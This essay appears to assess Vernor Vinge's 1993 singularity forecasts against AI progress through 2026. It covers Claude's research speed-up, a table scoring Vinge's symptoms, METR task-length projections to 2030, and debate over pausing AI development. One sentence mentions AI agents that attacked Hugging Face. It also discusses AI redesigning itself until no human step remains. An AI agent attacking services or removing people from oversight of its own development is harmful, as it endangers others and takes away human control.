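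The evidence on whether AI exceeds humans is very uneven. Claude's 52-fold speed-up is superhuman in any ordinary sense, but four times out of five it chooses a worse research direction than a person who is choosing well. Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". That may be right, but Vinge's definition requires AI to surpass people in nearly every domain.

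Altman wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it. The same reasoning would have made the telephone network more powerful than any human a century ago.

Teams of people and machines may be closer to Vinge's threshold than machines alone. He thought amplifying humans was an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, and a researcher who produces several times as much with Claude as without it is an amplified human. But the gain so far is mostly in speed and volume, so it is closer to weak superhumanity than to strong superhumanity.

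### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge named things to watch for on the way to the singularity, in the 1993 essay and in his 1998 replies to critics. Six of them are specific enough to score at the end of 2026:

| Symptom | Year named | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of a singularity becomes commonplace | 1993 | Present |
| Automation reaches higher and higher jobs | 1993 | Present |
| Lasting technological unemployment | 1993 and 1998 | Not established |
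| Research groups no longer lack skilled people | 1998 | Partly present |
| Hardware keeps improving instead of levelling off | 1993 | Present, with a change of method |
| Large systems come from non-deterministic, biological methods | 1998 | Strongly present |

The first symptom is weak evidence, because people who sell AI have a reason to say that history is at a turning point. The word "singularity" is now common in the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter about what will happen "as we get deeper into the singularity".

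Automation has moved on to higher-level work since 1993, when Vinge had in mind programs that did algebra and drew engineering plans. At Anthropic, people are increasingly left with the work of its most senior staff, deciding which problems are worth solving. Vinge also expected a shrinking elite to do the truly productive work. Anthropic's prediction that 100 people will do the work of 1,000 is an optimistic version of the same idea.

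The jobs have mostly not disappeared. In 1998 Vinge specified that he meant true and persistent unemployment, "not just job slots moving to new sectors". Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that they saw no widespread displacement of American workers, but that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. It will take years to learn whether this gap is the first sign of what Vinge described or whether these young people will find work elsewhere, as displaced workers usually have.

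Vinge thought one symptom of a developing singularity would be that the most effective research groups no longer suffered crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Claude now does a great deal of engineering work. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But the shortage is now of people who can review the results and choose which ideas to pursue, and Anthropic says it has far more ideas than it can pursue.

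Around 2005, processors stopped getting much faster at running a single sequence of instructions. Vinge had feared that hardware progress might slow at about that time because chips would become too complex to design, but the main cause was that faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers put more processors side by side instead. That was awkward for much existing software, but it suited neural networks, whose arithmetic splits easily into parts that run at the same time.

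Growth since then has come partly from buying more chips, which increases total computing power without improving each chip. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge asks only that exponential growth continue long enough "to create our post-human successors", so buying more chips serves that purpose as well as inventing better ones, as long as the money lasts. Clark discusses the writer Dwarkesh Patel's argument that computing power could become ten times more expensive as AI companies bid for it. Such bidding is the opposite of the falling demand for hardware that Vinge listed in 2007 as a sign of failure.

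The symptom about biological methods is Vinge's best forecast. He made it in 1998, when most programmers wrote every instruction by hand, and expected it to come true in ten or fifteen years. In 2012, a neural network trained on graphics chips won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the rest of the field soon adopted the method. Anthropic's researchers now write about the "biology" of a language model. They mean the word fairly literally, because the model's internal mechanisms develop during training and researchers have to examine them afterward to learn how they work.

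Conventional programming is still in use, and trained networks now write much of the code, which still has to pass exact tests. Vinge expected engineers to accept some animal unpredictability even in systems on which lives depend, and cited Lassie, the faithful dog of film and television, as a precedent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a less reassuring example of such unpredictability.

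The biological symptom makes it much less likely that people will never learn to build large, capable software. It is weaker evidence on whether such software will surpass the best humans. All the symptoms now present would also appear if AI kept improving for a few more years and then stalled, which Anthropic considers unlikely but includes among its three scenarios.

### The window from 2005 to 2030

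No superhuman mind appeared before 2005, as Vinge predicted. He also expected one by the end of 2030, which leaves four years as of the end of 2026.

Vinge's abstract predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It is not yet possible to tell whether the prediction was right, because nobody knows whether current methods lead to a superhuman mind. If they do, one could argue that the means already existed in 2023 and needed only more chips and time.

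The trend Anthropic relies on most can be roughly projected to 2030. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2026 that length was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If it doubles every four months, as Anthropic says it has lately, it will pass 200,000 hours by the end of 2030, which is more than a century of full-time work for one person. That would be very hard to explain without a superhuman mind. If it doubles every seven months, as it did earlier, it will reach about 3,400 hours, or less than two years of work, which would be compatible with a tireless, competent employee. Both projections extend nearly five years into the future from only a few years of data, all on software tasks with clear answers.

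Politics might also affect when the singularity happens. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A few such delays would not move the singularity past 2030, but a general agreement to delay might. That would count against Vinge's argument as well as his date, because he held that competition would defeat any attempt to prevent it.

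So far, AI companies mostly reason as Vinge predicted. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But Anthropic has also considered how an agreement to pause could work, which Vinge did not. Several laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that missile treaties took decades to build.

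Vinge's forecast of a superhuman mind by 2030 is a better one than it seemed for most of the period it covers. In 2015, most researchers would have thought this a remote prospect. AI developers now plan for such a mind, but current systems' weaknesses in judgement and self-understanding are serious enough that 2030 could easily pass without one.

### One line, several lines or a gradient

Vinge's single line is still usable, and no machine has crossed it. But we can learn almost nothing from it about the events of 2025 and 2026, which all fell short of it.

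Separate thresholds describe those events much better, because AI has approached them at different rates. Any agent that plans its work has foresight. Self-redesign is well under way, with people in charge. Models exceed humans at some tasks and fall well short at others, and self-understanding has barely begun. Natural selection lacks all four, and Vinge's comparison with it encouraged people to expect them to arrive together.

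Altman and Clark are at least right that AI crosses each threshold gradually. The share of research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, and AI did not begin to redesign itself on any single day in that period.

A smooth rise in the share of work that AI does can still speed up a project abruptly. As with Max More's slower collaborators, the part that people still do limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share s of a project in almost no time, the project can go at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast, which is 5 times at 80 per cent, 10 at 90 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. Going from 98 to 99 per cent raises this limit by 50, while going from nothing to 80 per cent raises it by only 4. At 100 per cent the formula is undefined, which mathematicians call a singularity. In practice, computing power and slow experiments would set a new limit well before that.

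The evidence therefore fits several gradients better than a single line. The point most worth marking is the one in Anthropic's June definition, where no human step remains. It lies near the end of the gradient of self-redesign, and a laboratory could reach it even if its AI systems understood themselves very little.
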